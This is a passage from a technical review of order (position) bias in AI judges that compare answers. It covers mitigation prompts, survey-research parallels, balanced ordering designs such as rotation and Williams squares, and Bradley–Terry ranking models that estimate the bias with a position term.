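| Judge | Standard prompt | With a warning | After self-review |
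|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.4% | 85.6% | 91.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.0% | 83.9% | 78.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 83.7% | 86.4% | 87.8% |

Each method helped two judges and hurt the third. Self-review improved results in 20 of the study's 21 combinations of judge and bias, all except position bias in gpt-oss-120b. Some of these changes are only about ten comparisons in 500 and could be chance. The gain for Opus 4.6 looks more solid, since repeated self-review runs gave 91% to 93%. A separate model trained to detect judging biases, including position bias, made all three judges less consistent, and Gemma fell to 60%.

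Even in the best result in the table, about one comparison in twelve still depends on order. A developer who wants to use a warning or a self-review has to test it on their own judge, labels and task, and that test already requires asking in both orders.

### Do models respond like people in surveys?

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran survey experiments on nine models, including versions of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* They took multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's panel of Americans and changed them in five ways known to shift people's answers. One change reversed the order of the options in 271 questions. As a control, they also made three changes that people can usually ignore, such as typing errors. Each model answered every version 50 times.

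No model matched the human pattern on all five changes, and every model shifted significantly after some of the harmless ones. The largest Llama 2 model without chat training came closest, but harmless changes still affected it on three of the five question sets. Models trained with human feedback reacted less to the changes that sway people and more to the typing errors. A shift after reordering is weak evidence of a human-like process, because these models also shifted when people wouldn't.

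Tjuatja and colleagues also tested whether models' answers shift more when uncertainty is higher, as some survey research suggests people's answers do. They measured uncertainty by how evenly a model's 50 answers were spread over the options. Uncertainty had no relationship with the size of the shift in seven of the nine models and a weak one in the other two.

Results from newer models and different tasks suggest the opposite. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had models choose between investment portfolios with stated returns and risks. One test offered the same portfolio twice, under two labels. An unbiased model should give each label half the probability, so any difference comes from position and label. The models did poorly on this test. Moving an option also changed how strongly a model preferred it, but this rarely changed the choice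 unless the two portfolios were almost equally attractive.

An added position effect should behave this way, and the pattern agrees with the judging studies in which close pairs and low-confidence verdicts flipped most. Of the satisficing account's predictions, the link between order and difficulty has the best support in models. The main exception is the 2023 opinion questions, which had no correct answer and were put to models much weaker than current ones.

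The forced readings also look like satisficing, in which survey respondents take shortcuts to save effort. Small judges pick the first option when they have no chance to work on the question, and they flip less with a little reasoning. But motivation applies to judges only by analogy. A respondent can stop reading halfway down a card, while a judge processes the whole prompt before it writes a word and carries no boredom or fatigue from one separate request to the next.

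The survey account's predictions about direction don't hold for AI judges either. It would suggest primacy, since a judge receives written text, but Padolsey's models leaned towards the second option, and GPT-5.4-mini favoured one slot on school texts and the other on student essays. Model capability also parallels respondents' education only loosely. Weaker models often flip more, but Opus 4.6 flipped more than the smaller Haiku 4.5 on the experiment pairs.

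Satisficing explains order effects least well in judges that reason at length, since their verdicts still change with the order after they examine both answers in detail. A closer parallel is Krosnick and Alwin's idea that people use the first options on a survey card as the standard for judging the rest. Researchers could test this in AI judges by placing a third answer of high or low quality before a fixed pair and checking whether the verdict on the pair changes.

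## What randomizing, rotating and asking in both orders remove

Instructions and longer reasoning don't reliably stop a judge from responding to order, so evaluators mostly control the order, as pollsters do. The common designs give different results even on a single pair of answers. In the earlier example, the quality gap x between answer X and the weaker answer Y is 0.4, and the judge's position effect β is 1. The judge picks X 80.2% of the time when X comes first and 35.4% when it comes second. An unbiased judge would pick X 59.9% of the time.

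| Design | Calls per pair | X's share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, X always first | 1 | 80.2% |
| Fixed order, Y always first | 1 | 35.4% |
| Random order | 1 | 57.8% on average |
| Balanced rotation | 1 | 57.8% |
| Swap-and-average | 2 | 57.8% |
| Both orders, counting flips as ties | 2 | 57.8% |
| Both orders, dropping flips | 2 | 69.0% of the remaining pairs |

None of them gives 59.9%. The balanced designs fall about two points short, and dropping flips overshoots by nine.

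### Keeping one order

Judging each pair in a fixed order takes only one call per pair, but it leaves any order effect in place. *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a video-editing benchmark, used Gemini 3 Pro to compare videos edited by people with videos edited by AI. Across three runs with the same pairs in the same order, the judge's verdicts agreed 83–87% of the time, but the AI systems' win rates shifted greatly when the order was reversed. The benchmark therefore reports the average over both orders, in which AI wins 62.1% of comparisons.

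Taking a majority vote over repeated calls in a fixed order increases the position bias. If the judge in the example votes three times with X first, X wins the majority 89.8% of the time, compared with 80.2% for a single call. With Y first, X's share falls from 35.4% to 28.8%. The gap between the two orders grows from 45 points to 61 because voting removes noise that was partly hiding the bias. For a separate comparison with human viewers, *MEDit-Bench* kept the human-edited video first and took the majority of three runs, so that comparison still includes the position bias.

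### Random order and balanced rotation

Tossing a coin for each pair to decide which answer comes first also takes one call. X then comes first about half the time, so its expected share is the average of 80.2% and 35.4%, or 57.8%. Two equally good answers have an expected share of 50% each. This works whichever slot the judge favours, and the evaluator doesn't need to know β.

Randomizing the order can still, by chance, put one model's answers first more often than the other's. Suppose models A and B are equally good, and A's answer comes first on 60 of 100 prompts. With a β of 1, A wins 54.6% of the comparisons. The imbalance shrinks as the number of prompts grows. On 10,000 prompts, an equally unlikely draw puts A first 51% of the time and raises its win rate by about half a percentage point.

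Balanced rotation removes this source of error without requiring extra judgments. The evaluator puts each model first on exactly half of the prompts, chosen at random. The balance has to hold for every pair of models and every judge, and Liu and colleagues warn that equal totals don't guarantee this. A model that always comes first against strong rivals and second against weak ones can be first half the time overall, but a judge that favors the first answer will overrate it against the strong rivals and underrate it against the weak ones.

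As in surveys, both designs leave each individual verdict dependent on its slot.

### Why averaging weakens a preference

Balanced designs remove the bias towards one position, but they also make the judge look less responsive to quality. Liu and colleagues derive the size of this effect in their paper on OSCAR, a ranking method that accounts for position.

Write σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) for the function that turns log-odds into a probability. If each order is equally likely and judge sensitivity is 1, the average chance that X wins at quality gap x is:

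m(x) = ½ × [σ(x + β) + σ(x − β)]

For equally good answers, x is 0. The two terms are then σ(β) and σ(−β), which always add up to 1, so m(0) is 50%, just as for an unbiased judge.

How strongly the average responds to quality is the slope of this curve. The slope of σ at any point is p(1 − p), where p is the probability there. An unbiased judge facing two equal answers has a p of ½ and a slope of ¼. A biased judge has a p of (1 + D)/2 in one order and (1 − D)/2 in the other, where D is its net first-slot preference. Both orders give the same slope:

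(1 + D)/2 × (1 − D)/2 = (1 − D²)/4

This slope is the unbiased slope multiplied by 1 − D². The averaged and unbiased curves both pass through 50% at this point, so the same factor applies on the log-odds scale. A judge that already picks the first answer 90% of the time will pick it only a little more often when it gets slightly better.

| Chance of picking the first of two equal answers | D | Response to quality that remains |
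|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.10 | 99% |
| 60% | 0.20 | 96% |
| 73% | 0.46 | 79% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4% |

A mild bias therefore removes almost none of the signal, while a severe one removes most of it. The judge in the example is in the middle row. By the formula, its gap of 0.4 should look like a gap of about 0.315, and the log-odds of 57.8% are 0.316. The formula is exact only for equal answers. At a gap of 3, the average looks like a gap of 2.61, which is 13% too small rather than the 21% given by the formula. Liu and colleagues prove that any position effect in the judge causes some weakening at every gap.

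When a single judge compares all the systems in randomized order, its order effect pulls win rates toward 50%. This shrinks the differences between the systems but usually leaves their ranking intact, and collecting more data doesn't correct the shrinkage.

Unbalanced orders reduce a judge's sensitivity more than balanced ones do. With a β of 1 and quality gaps spread between 0 and 1, a judge keeps about 80% of its sensitivity when the orders are balanced. Liu and colleagues calculate that it keeps 53% if the better answer comes first in only 40% of comparisons.

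### The prediction in real judges

To test the formula, Liu and colleagues used published verdicts from 18 judges on 990 questions. They used 594 of the questions to estimate each judge's β and the quality of the models that had written the answers. On another 198, they estimated each judge's sensitivity twice, first ignoring position and then including the β they had already estimated. The formula predicts that the first sensitivity estimate divided by the second equals 1 − D².

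Fifteen judges had usable ratios. Predicted and observed ratios correlated at 0.99 on a logarithmic scale, and the observed ratios were 3% higher on average (95% interval, 2% lower to 8% higher). Any judge that follows the logistic model has to produce roughly this pattern, so the result is best read as evidence that the model, with its constant shift in the log-odds, describes these judges well.

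Averaging verdicts from matched swaps left Llama-4-Scout with only 54% of the sensitivity it had in a statistical model that included position, and gemma-3n-E4B with 71%. By the formula, 54% corresponds to a judge that picks the first of two equal answers about 84% of the time. The median judge kept 93%, so averaging reduced sensitivity only slightly for most of these judges.

How much position bias rotation removes depends on the scale on which the bias adds up. *BayesBench* (2026), a test of how models update their beliefs, includes a short proof that rotating the options cancels position bias exactly. The proof assumes that each position adds a fixed amount to an option's probability. If that were true, the 57.8% in the example would be the judge's real preference.

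A single pair can't show which assumption is right, but order can't shift every pair by the same number of percentage points. When two answers are equally good, the judge in the example gives the first 73% and the second 27%, a shift of 23 points from 50%. The same shift would give an answer that deserved 95% an impossible 118% in the first slot. The studies in which order mattered less when the answers differed more in quality also fit the log-odds assumption better.

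If a judge reports probabilities, an evaluator can avoid the weakening by averaging log-odds instead, which recovers the true gap of 0.4 in the example. This depends on the judge's extreme probabilities being accurate, because 99% and 99.9% are far apart in log-odds.

### What the second call buys

Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results takes twice as many judgments as using one random order, and the expected result is the same. However, it cancels the judge's lean toward one position within each pair rather than only across the whole set, and it shows the evaluator which verdicts changed with the order.

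For the same number of calls, asking in both orders is modestly more precise than randomizing the order. Suppose two models are equally good on every prompt, β is 1 and the evaluator makes 400 calls. Judging 400 prompts once each, in random order, estimates the win rate to within 4.9 points either way. Judging 200 prompts in both orders narrows that to 4.3. This advantage disappears if the models' relative quality varies a lot from prompt to prompt, because asking in both orders covers half as many prompts. For leaderboards, where the limited number of prompts causes most of the uncertainty, it is often better to use the second call on a new prompt.

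When the two verdicts disagree, evaluators usually record a tie, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends in its advice on position bias. For a judge that returns only a letter, this is equivalent to swap-and-average, because both methods give each answer half a win.

Recording a tie can discard information about which answer the judge prefers. Suppose the judge in the example always returns its more likely verdict. When X is first, that verdict is X, which has a probability of 80.2%. When Y is first, it is Y, with a probability of 64.6%. The result is a tie, even though X has the higher average probability across the two orders.

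Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had Llama-3.1-8B compare answers in both orders, with a tie as a third option. On the RewardBench test set, merging the two verdicts gave an accuracy of 56.7%, counting a tie as half right. Averaging the probabilities from both orders and then picking the most likely verdict gave 73.1%. The two methods differ only when the orders produce different verdicts, so the whole gain came from those pairs. For the larger GPT-4o, a similar change added less than one point.

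Forcing a winner can increase prediction error because it treats a narrow lead as a certain one. In the same test, the squared error of Llama's predictions rose from 0.240 to 0.265. Keeping the averaged judgment as a number instead lowered the error to between 0.207 and 0.222 and kept the accuracy at about 73%.

### What happens when flips are dropped

Some developers discard every flipped pair and keep only those with the same winner in both orders. Under the logistic model with independent verdicts, this removes the position effect completely. Multiplying X's odds in the two orders gives the odds of two wins for X against two wins for Y:

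exp(x + β) × exp(x − β) = exp(2x)

β has cancelled, but the log-odds are now 2x instead of x. In the example they are 0.8, so X wins 69.0% of the kept pairs when an unbiased judge would give it 59.9%. The doubling has nothing to do with position. An unbiased judge that compared each pair twice in the same order, and kept only the verdicts that agreed, would also give 69.0%.

If all pairs had the same quality gap, the evaluator could correct the win rate on the kept pairs by halving its log-odds. Real pairs differ, and those with larger gaps are more likely to be kept. Suppose half of the pairs have a gap of 0.4 and half a gap of 3. The judge picks the same answer in both orders on 41% of the small-gap pairs and 87% of the large-gap pairs, so about two-thirds of the kept pairs have the large gap. The better answer wins 89.8% of the kept pairs, whereas an unbiased judge would pick it on 77.6%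 of all pairs and swap-and-average gives 75.5%.

Awuni and colleagues saw a similar jump in real data. They measured how much extra support a judge gives to answers from its own model family, such as a Qwen judge comparing a Qwen answer with a Llama one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the extra support was 0.067 when they counted flips as ties and 0.211 when they dropped flips.

Dropping flipped pairs tripled the measured preference for two reasons. First, flipped pairs count as zero, and 55.4% of pairs flipped. Removing them would have raised the preference from 0.067 to about 0.15 if every judge had kept the same share of its pairs. The rest of the increase came from a change in the judges' weights. The Qwen judge was consistent on 57.9% of its pairs and the Gemma judge on 21.2%, so dropping flips gave Qwen almost three times Gemma's weight.

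Awuni and colleagues therefore do not treat 0.211 as a corrected estimate or an upper bound. The problem is selection on the outcome, like reporting only the survey respondents who gave the same answer twice.

Consistency doesn't guarantee a good label either. The hypothetical judge that ignores the answers and outputs "A" 90% of the time still picks the same winner in both orders on 18% of pairs, and either answer is equally likely to be that winner.

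### Repeating only the disputed pairs

Asking again keeps the flipped pairs, but it can take many calls. In *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025) tested three unnamed models on five datasets, comparing each pair up to 12 times in each order. Accuracy stopped improving after those 24 calls.

They noticed that for at least 93% of pairs in every test, the judge gave the same verdict all 12 times in at least one of the two orders. Their explanation is that in this order the judge's preferred answer was in its preferred slot, so both preferences favored the same answer. In the other order the two preferences conflict, and the verdict may vary.

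This suggests a rule in which the evaluator asks in both orders and repeats this until one answer has more votes. Suppose the judge picks X three times when X comes first, and picks Y, Y and then X when Y comes first. The votes are tied after two calls and after four, but X leads four to two after six, so the evaluator stops. The rule used 81% fewer calls than asking 24 times per pair, with about the same accuracy.

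Under the logistic model, the example pair needs 4.9 calls on average. X wins 69.0% of the time, the same as when the evaluator drops flips, but almost no pairs are discarded. The rule can't help if the judge always picks the first slot on a close pair, because the pair stays tied however often the evaluator asks.

Vardasbi and colleagues also found that the same judge could favour the earlier answer on some pairs and the later one on others in the same dataset. Asking in both orders works for either kind of pair, but a single correction for the whole dataset would adjust some pairs in the wrong direction.

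### Lists of answers

Judging two answers in both orders covers every possibility, but ten answers can be arranged in more than 3.6 million ways, so an evaluator has to choose a few orders to test.

Randomizing the order is often good enough when results are totaled over many rankings. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) had GPT-5.2 rank five models' answers to 3,000 questions, five times per question, in a new random order each time. An answer was ranked first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, depending on its place in the prompt. With no order effect, the figure would be 20% for every place. Over 15,000 rankings, each model appears in each place about 3,000 times, so the order effect hardly changes the totals. On a single question, though, a given model has a one-in-three chance of never being shown first in five random orders.

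Cyclic rotation, which moves the first item to the end each time, prevents that but keeps the items in the same circular order. Suppose a judge's verdict shifts when A comes before B, when B comes before C and when C comes before A. Two of these three conditions hold in each of the rotations A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. The effect is equally strong in all three, so averaging over them can't reduce it. In the reversed orders, only one condition holds.

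Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *Rotation Is Not Enough*, call this pattern a precedence cycle. It is cancelled by a Williams square, a Latin square that also balances neighbours, like the second four-item square in the survey section. A Williams square contains the reverse of each of its rows and needs the same number of calls as rotation.

Yuan and Yuan had five judges pick the best of four answers to 500 questions, in all 24 orders. They took the average over all 24 as the target and calculated how much of the variation due to order was left after only four calls. Four random orders leave 21.7% for any judge. The other designs did better:

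| Judge | Two random orders and their reversals | Cyclic rotation | Williams square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.2% | 10.3% | 4.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 12.4% | 10.2% | 7.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.4% | 6.0% | 3.3% |
| Olmo-Hybrid-7B | 21.4% | 10.8% | 5.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 13.0% | 8.7% | 5.0% |

On multiple-choice questions with six options, the Williams square left 2.0–6.6% in seven models, compared with 4.5–13.5% for rotation and 16–17% for random orders.

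The effect on accuracy is smaller. Qwen3.8-27B chose the right answer 83.9% of the time with one order, 86.8% with rotation and 87.8% with the Williams square. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 49.1%, 61.9% and 62.0%. Nearly all of the benefit comes from using several balanced orders, and the choice of square adds about a point at most. On the multiple-choice questions, the Williams square's average gain over rotation was 0.7 points, below the threshold the researchers had set in advance. The judges in this study chose a letter without writing any reasoning, so judges that reason may behave differently.

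Rotation is riskier as a test for order effects than as a remedy. An evaluator who checks a judge only on rotations can't detect precedence cycles. In the six-option experiment, such a check missed 5–14% of the variation due to order.

When the number of items is odd, a design that puts each item in each place equally often and includes the reverse of every order needs twice as many orders as items. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) uses such a design for a scale with five score options, with five rotations forwards and five backwards.

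### Can randomization remove order bias?

Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) argue in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* that randomizing the order or taking a majority vote doesn't eliminate judges' biases, even on average, because those biases point in different directions.

Randomizing the order of two answers cancels a judge's bias towards one slot, on average, because each answer gets the favoured slot half the time. The bias cancels within each judge's own verdicts, so it doesn't matter if different judges favour different slots. Two equally good systems will tie in expectation.

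Katoch and colleagues' evidence comes from data in which answer order was not balanced. In the MT-Bench verdicts they analysed, claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first, and the reverse was true of llama-13b. Collecting more verdicts on the same schedule would preserve the distortion, but randomizing the order would remove it. Their argument is stronger for the other biases they discuss, such as a preference for long answers, because those affect an answer in either position.

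The claim holds for single verdicts, which depend on the slot as much as before. It also holds for the strength of the averaged preference. When the answers are close to equal in quality, that strength stays at about 1 − D² of its full value, however many pairs the evaluator adds.

Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, study judges that accept or reject a batch of items one after another, so that earlier verdicts can shift later ones. Randomizing the order and averaging the verdicts finds the best item, given enough data and a clear enough gap between that item and the rest. But when the aim is to compare two groups of items, the result can stay biased however much data is collected, while the evaluator becomes more confident in it.

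Even with perfectly random orders, the measured difference between two groups can depend on how the judge reacts to earlier items. In an invented example, two research proposals in one group each have log-odds of acceptance of 1. In another group, one proposal has log-odds of 3 and the other −1, so the average is the same. On average, the judge accepts 73.1% of the first group and 61.1% of the second. That gap comes from averaging percentages instead of log-odds, not from order. Now suppose earlier verdicts make the judge stricter and lower all the log-odds by 1. Randomization exposes both groups to the same strictness, but acceptance falls by 23 points in the first group and 11 in the second, leaving both at 50%.

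### Matching the design to the purpose

A ranking pools many verdicts, so errors that cancel do little harm and covering a wide range of prompts matters most. Labels are used individually, so asking in both orders is worth the extra call. A reward must have the right size as well as the right sign, but training uses so many rewards that even one extra call per pair can take too much compute.

| Purpose | Suitable design | Calls per pair | What remains |
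|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking systems | Rotation balanced for every pair of systems and every judge, on as many prompts as possible, with a random subset in both orders to measure β | 1, plus the subset | Win rates too close to 50% |
| Labelling single pairs | Both orders, averaging probabilities where the judge reports them, with a mark on flipped pairs and repeat calls for important ones | 2 or more | Uncertain labels on close pairs; dropping them leaves mostly easy pairs |
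| Rewarding a policy | Both orders, with the average as a graded reward; if that costs too much, a random slot for each answer | 2, or 1 with more noise | Rewards that respond too weakly to small improvements |

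## Estimating the order effect in a ranking model

Balancing the order of answers leaves win rates too close to 50%, and evaluators can only do it before they collect judgments. Analysts can avoid both problems by adding the order effect to the Bradley–Terry model and estimating it together with the scores. They can do this with existing judgments if someone recorded which answer came first and the orders varied in a way that lets analysts distinguish the order effect from the scores.

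### The position term

The statisticians Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver extended the Bradley–Terry model to order effects in 1977. The classical form multiplies the strength of whichever item comes first by a constant. In the first example of the Bradley–Terry model, answers X and Y had strengths of 4.48 and 1.65, so X should win 73% of the time. If the constant is 2.72, X wins 12.2 / (12.2 + 1.65) = 88% of the time when it comes first. When Y comes first, its strength rises to 4.48, and X wins half the time.

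Multiplying a strength is the same as adding to the log-odds. The constant 2.72 is e¹, so this judge has a position effect β of 1:

log-odds that the first answer wins = s(first) − s(second) + β

One β is enough for one judge, but different judges can lean in opposite directions. In the largest dataset that Liu and colleagues analysed, 15 of the 18 judges favoured the first slot and three favoured the second. Their model, OSCAR, therefore gives each judge k its own position effect as well as its own sensitivity γ:

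log-odds that judge k picks the first answer = γₖ × (s(first) − s(second)) + βₖ

Each s is the score of a model that wrote answers, and all judges share these scores. A fitting program searches for the scores, sensitivities and position effects that make the recorded verdicts most likely. Doubling every score and halving every sensitivity would leave all predictions unchanged, so Liu and colleagues fix one judge's sensitivity at 1. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) also gives each judge its own scores, because judges can disagree about which models are good.

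Cai and colleagues show that it is better to model the raw verdicts than to average the two orders first, because the averaged verdicts of a biased judge usually fit no set of Bradley–Terry scores. Suppose X is 1.5 better than Y, Y is 1.5 better than Z, and the order effect β is 1. After averaging, each of these gaps looks like 1.227, which adds up to 2.45. But the direct comparison of X with Z looks like a gap of 2.61, so no three scores fit all three gaps. The mismatch is small here, so averaging is a decent approximation.

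### When the data can separate position from quality

Suppose a judge compares answers from models P, Q and R in the following orders and gives so many verdicts that the log-odds are exact.

| First | Second | Log-odds that the first wins |
|---|---|---|
| P | Q | 1.4 |
| Q | R | 1.4 |
| P | R | 1.8 |

Each of the first two rows gives only the sum of a quality gap and β. The third row lets us separate them, because P's quality lead over Q plus Q's quality lead over R must equal P's quality lead over R. Adding the first two rows and subtracting the third therefore cancels the quality gaps and leaves β + β − β, so β = 1.4 + 1.4 − 1.8 = 1.0. Subtracting β from each row gives quality gaps of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8.

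Cai and colleagues generalize this. The analyst can estimate β if the comparisons connect all the items and at least one loop of comparisons has a nonzero total. A loop starts at any item, follows comparisons from item to item and returns to the start. Each step adds +1 to the total if the item being left came first in that comparison and −1 if it came second. In the example, the loop from P to Q to R and back to P gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

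Any loop of three items meets the condition, even if no pair is shown in both orders, because three numbers that are each +1 or −1 can't add up to zero. The simplest way to meet it is to show a single pair in both orders, which makes a loop of two steps. The step from X to Y counts +1 when X came first, and the step back from Y to X counts +1 when Y came first, so the total is 2.

A chain of comparisons with no loop can't identify the order effect, and neither can some loops of four. Suppose a benchmark compares new models with two baselines and always puts the baseline first. Each step from a baseline to a new model counts +1 and each step back −1, so every loop adds up to zero. A judge with a β of 1 then gives the same verdicts as an unbiased judge that rates both baselines one point higher. Adding prompts or new models wouldn't distinguish the two judges, but comparing the baselines with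 each other or swapping the order within some pairs would.

An estimate of the order effect from loops of three depends more on the model being right than an estimate from swaps does. The leftover equals β only if the quality gaps are additive. If a judge prefers P to Q, Q to R and R to P for reasons unrelated to order, the leftover also includes that circular preference. A swap compares the same two answers in both orders, so it doesn't require additive gaps.

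Loops of three can still work in practice. Cai and colleagues took verdicts from five order-sensitive judges on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on chatbot answers. They gradually removed the swapped copies until each pair of models appeared in only one order. The fits with a position term predicted human votes about equally well throughout.

Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a usable estimate. If one model wins all its comparisons, for example, its best-fitting score is infinite. When Cai and colleagues ranked 20 models from human votes alone, they needed 800 votes to get finite scores in every random split of the data.

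### Why the same approach fails for length

Many judges also prefer long answers, and it is tempting to add a length term in the same way. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that comparisons alone can't separate the effect of a fixed feature, such as an answer's length, from quality. Let each answer have a score s and a length x, and let c be the judge's taste for length. For any number δ, the analyst can add δ times its length to every answer's score and lower c by δ:

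[s(X) + δx(X)] − [s(Y) + δx(Y)] + (c − δ)[x(X) − x(Y)] = s(X) − s(Y) + c[x(X) − x(Y)]

The δ terms cancel, so every verdict is as likely as before. Suppose a judge picks a long answer over a short one with log-odds of 1. The long answer may be better by 1, the two may be equally good with the judge adding 1 for length, or the short answer may be better by 1 with the judge adding 2 for length.

This argument doesn't apply to position because an answer can appear in either slot, whereas its length is the same in every comparison. If an evaluator always shows an answer in the same slot, as in the benchmark with fixed baselines, its position is fixed too, and the argument applies.

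Collecting more data doesn't determine c. Xu and colleagues varied c on 48 sets of real verdicts, and the model fit equally well each time, to four decimal places. The same was true with 26 times as many comparisons. Software will still return a value for c if the analyst adds a prior, which is an assumption, made before seeing the data, about which values are likely. In this model, the usual prior amounts to assuming that length and quality are unrelated, and the estimate depends on that assumption.

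The correction works when the assumption is true. Xu and colleagues had judges compare answers in sets of 30 where length was unrelated to quality. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the correction raised the share of the five best answers that the ranking found from 50% to 82%. But when longer answers tend to be better, the correction can make the ranking worse. This began at a correlation between length and quality of 0.22 to 0.60, depending on the setup.

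Their solution works like a swap. The evaluator writes a short and a long version of the same content, so one quality score appears with two lengths. Of the designs they studied, only this one let them estimate the length effect from comparisons alone.

OSCAR also includes a length term, but scores models rather than single answers. Each model's answers vary in length from prompt to prompt. If a model's longer answers are also its better ones, the estimated length effect could still mix a preference for longer answers with a difference in quality.

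A judge's preference for its own model family can raise the same difficulty as length. Liu and colleagues prove that if all the judges and ranked models come from two families, comparisons can't separate favouritism from quality. A judge from a third family can separate the two, because it favours neither family.

### What the position term changes

To see how much each term helps, Liu and colleagues reanalysed 65,208 verdicts from four datasets. They fitted several versions of the model on two-thirds of the prompts and predicted the verdicts on the rest. The table shows how much each added term lowered log loss, the average penalty on those predictions, compared with a model that had only scores and sensitivities.

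| Dataset | Position | Length | Own family | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-House | 22.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 17.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 17.9% |
| MT-Bench | 16.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 16.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | 14.0% | 1.0% | 0.4% | 15.1% |

Assigning a 50% probability to every verdict gives a log loss of 0.693. On the In-House data, using scores and sensitivities lowers it to 0.623, and adding the position term lowers it to 0.482. Knowing which answer came first therefore reduces the log loss about twice as much as the scores and sensitivities do.

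How much the position term improves predictions depends on the judges. Three of the 18 In-House judges would pick the first of two equally good answers at least 95% of the time. Many leading judges of 2026 show little or no position bias on ordinary chat answers, so the term would help much less for them.

Analysts sometimes drop judges with low sensitivity or give them less weight. But if the model has no position term, a judge with position bias can look insensitive even when the orders are balanced, because averaging over the two orders makes its preferences look weaker. An earlier analysis published sensitivities for eight of the In-House judges, and ranking these judges by sensitivity almost exactly reversed their ranking by slot imbalance (correlation −0.98).

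On three of the four datasets, adding the position term changed which three judges had the lowest sensitivity. On UltraFeedback, Mixtral-8x7B's sensitivity rose from 0.014 to 0.604, which moved it from 19th to 15th of 20 judges. In a separate test on the In-House data, however, Mixtral's estimated sensitivity was zero even with the position term.

Adding the position term can also change which chatbot ranks first. On MT-Bench, the ranking model without the term placed claude-v1 first among six chatbots and GPT-4 second. Adding the term swapped those two and left the other four in place. A ranking based on 1,689 human votes on the same answers also puts GPT-4 first.

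In Liu and colleagues' simulations, a ranking model without bias terms became more misleading with more data. Its 95% intervals for the chance of one model beating another contained the true value 55% of the time with 1,000 judgments but only 36% with 10,000, because more data narrowed the intervals around the wrong value. The full model, with bias terms, avoided this problem, but the simulated judges behaved exactly as that model assumes.

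Cai and colleagues tested the position term on more than 410,000 new verdicts. They had 21 judges, 18 with open weights and three commercial, compare answers from Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM in both orders. They then kept only the five judges with the most flips and deleted 95% of the swapped copies. Finally, they added eight artificial judges that picked the first answer 90% of the time, regardless of its content. Ranking models fitted with a position term predicted human votes about as well as before, while those fitted without one predicted them less accurately.

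### Estimates for individual judges

A fitted β also describes the judge. Zhang and colleagues used their model, BayesJudge, to estimate the position effects of three judges on pairs of summaries from the SummEval dataset. The table shows their estimates converted to the scale used here, and its last column shows the results of the simpler flip formula.

| Judge | β from BayesJudge | Picks the second of two equal answers | First slot wins twice | Second slot wins twice | β from flips |
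|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.2 | 55% | 38 | 68 | −0.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.1 | 76% | 27 | 273 | −1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −4.7 | 99% | 1 | 794 | −3.3 |

All three estimates indicate a bias toward the second slot, but the one for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is also compatible with no bias. The two methods give nearly the same estimates for the first two judges. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the estimate from the flip formula depends heavily on a single first-slot flip, so its exact value is uncertain, but the bias is clearly severe.

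Position effects differ just as much between judges on the factual answers that Xu and colleagues used. The fitted effect was 0.35 for Llama-3.1-8B, 1.08 for Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B and −1.30 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

An average over judges can hide such differences. Katoch and colleagues used MT-Bench verdicts to estimate an average position effect and each judge's deviation from it. The average was −0.165, which means an average judge would pick the first of two equally good answers about 46% of the time. They say this confirms a preference for the second slot, but their reported 95% interval, −0.253 to +0.076, includes zero. The interval would be centred on the estimate if its upper end were −0.076, so the plus sign may be a misprint.

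Even if the average were clearly negative, it would be a poor guide to any one judge's order effect, because the standard deviation across judges was 0.337, twice the size of the average. If the effects are normally distributed, about three judges in ten favour the first slot. The spread is hard to interpret because Katoch and colleagues describe the comparisons as GPT-4's verdicts and name no other judge.

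Correcting for position, length and family together reversed the order of about one in ten pairs of models in the ranking. The paper doesn't report how much of this came from position alone.

### Is the effect the same on every pair?

All of these models assume that a judge's position effect, β, is constant. A constant β would produce the higher flip rates on close pairs, so those rates are not evidence against the assumption.

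A bigger problem is that the order effect can change direction between tasks. In Brocai and Becker's data, GPT-5.4-mini's flips give a β of about 1.7 on school texts and −1.7 on student essays. An analyst who pooled equal numbers of flips from the two tasks would get a β of zero and leave the order effect uncorrected in both.

The order effect can also vary within a task, as it did for some of Vardasbi and colleagues' judges. Perplexity Decider's order effects cancelled out over the whole set. For a judge like this, a single β would be close to zero, and the fitted model would treat the judge's repeatable flips as chance.

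Cai and colleagues simulated this kind of variation by letting each judge's position effect differ from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of up to 1, while still fitting one β per judge. In the version that relies most on the AI judges, the correlation between the estimated and true rankings fell from 0.98 to 0.93, which was still better than the 0.89 from human votes alone. The fits with a position term beat the one without at every level of variation, and the fitted β came close to each judge's average effect. However, the simulated variation was random. If a judge's bias depends on the task, and some models appear first more often on certain tasks, the errors could favour those models.

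One way to reduce the risk is to estimate a separate β for each judge on each task, which requires enough flips in each combination. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that their model suits fairly uniform tasks with many observations per judge.

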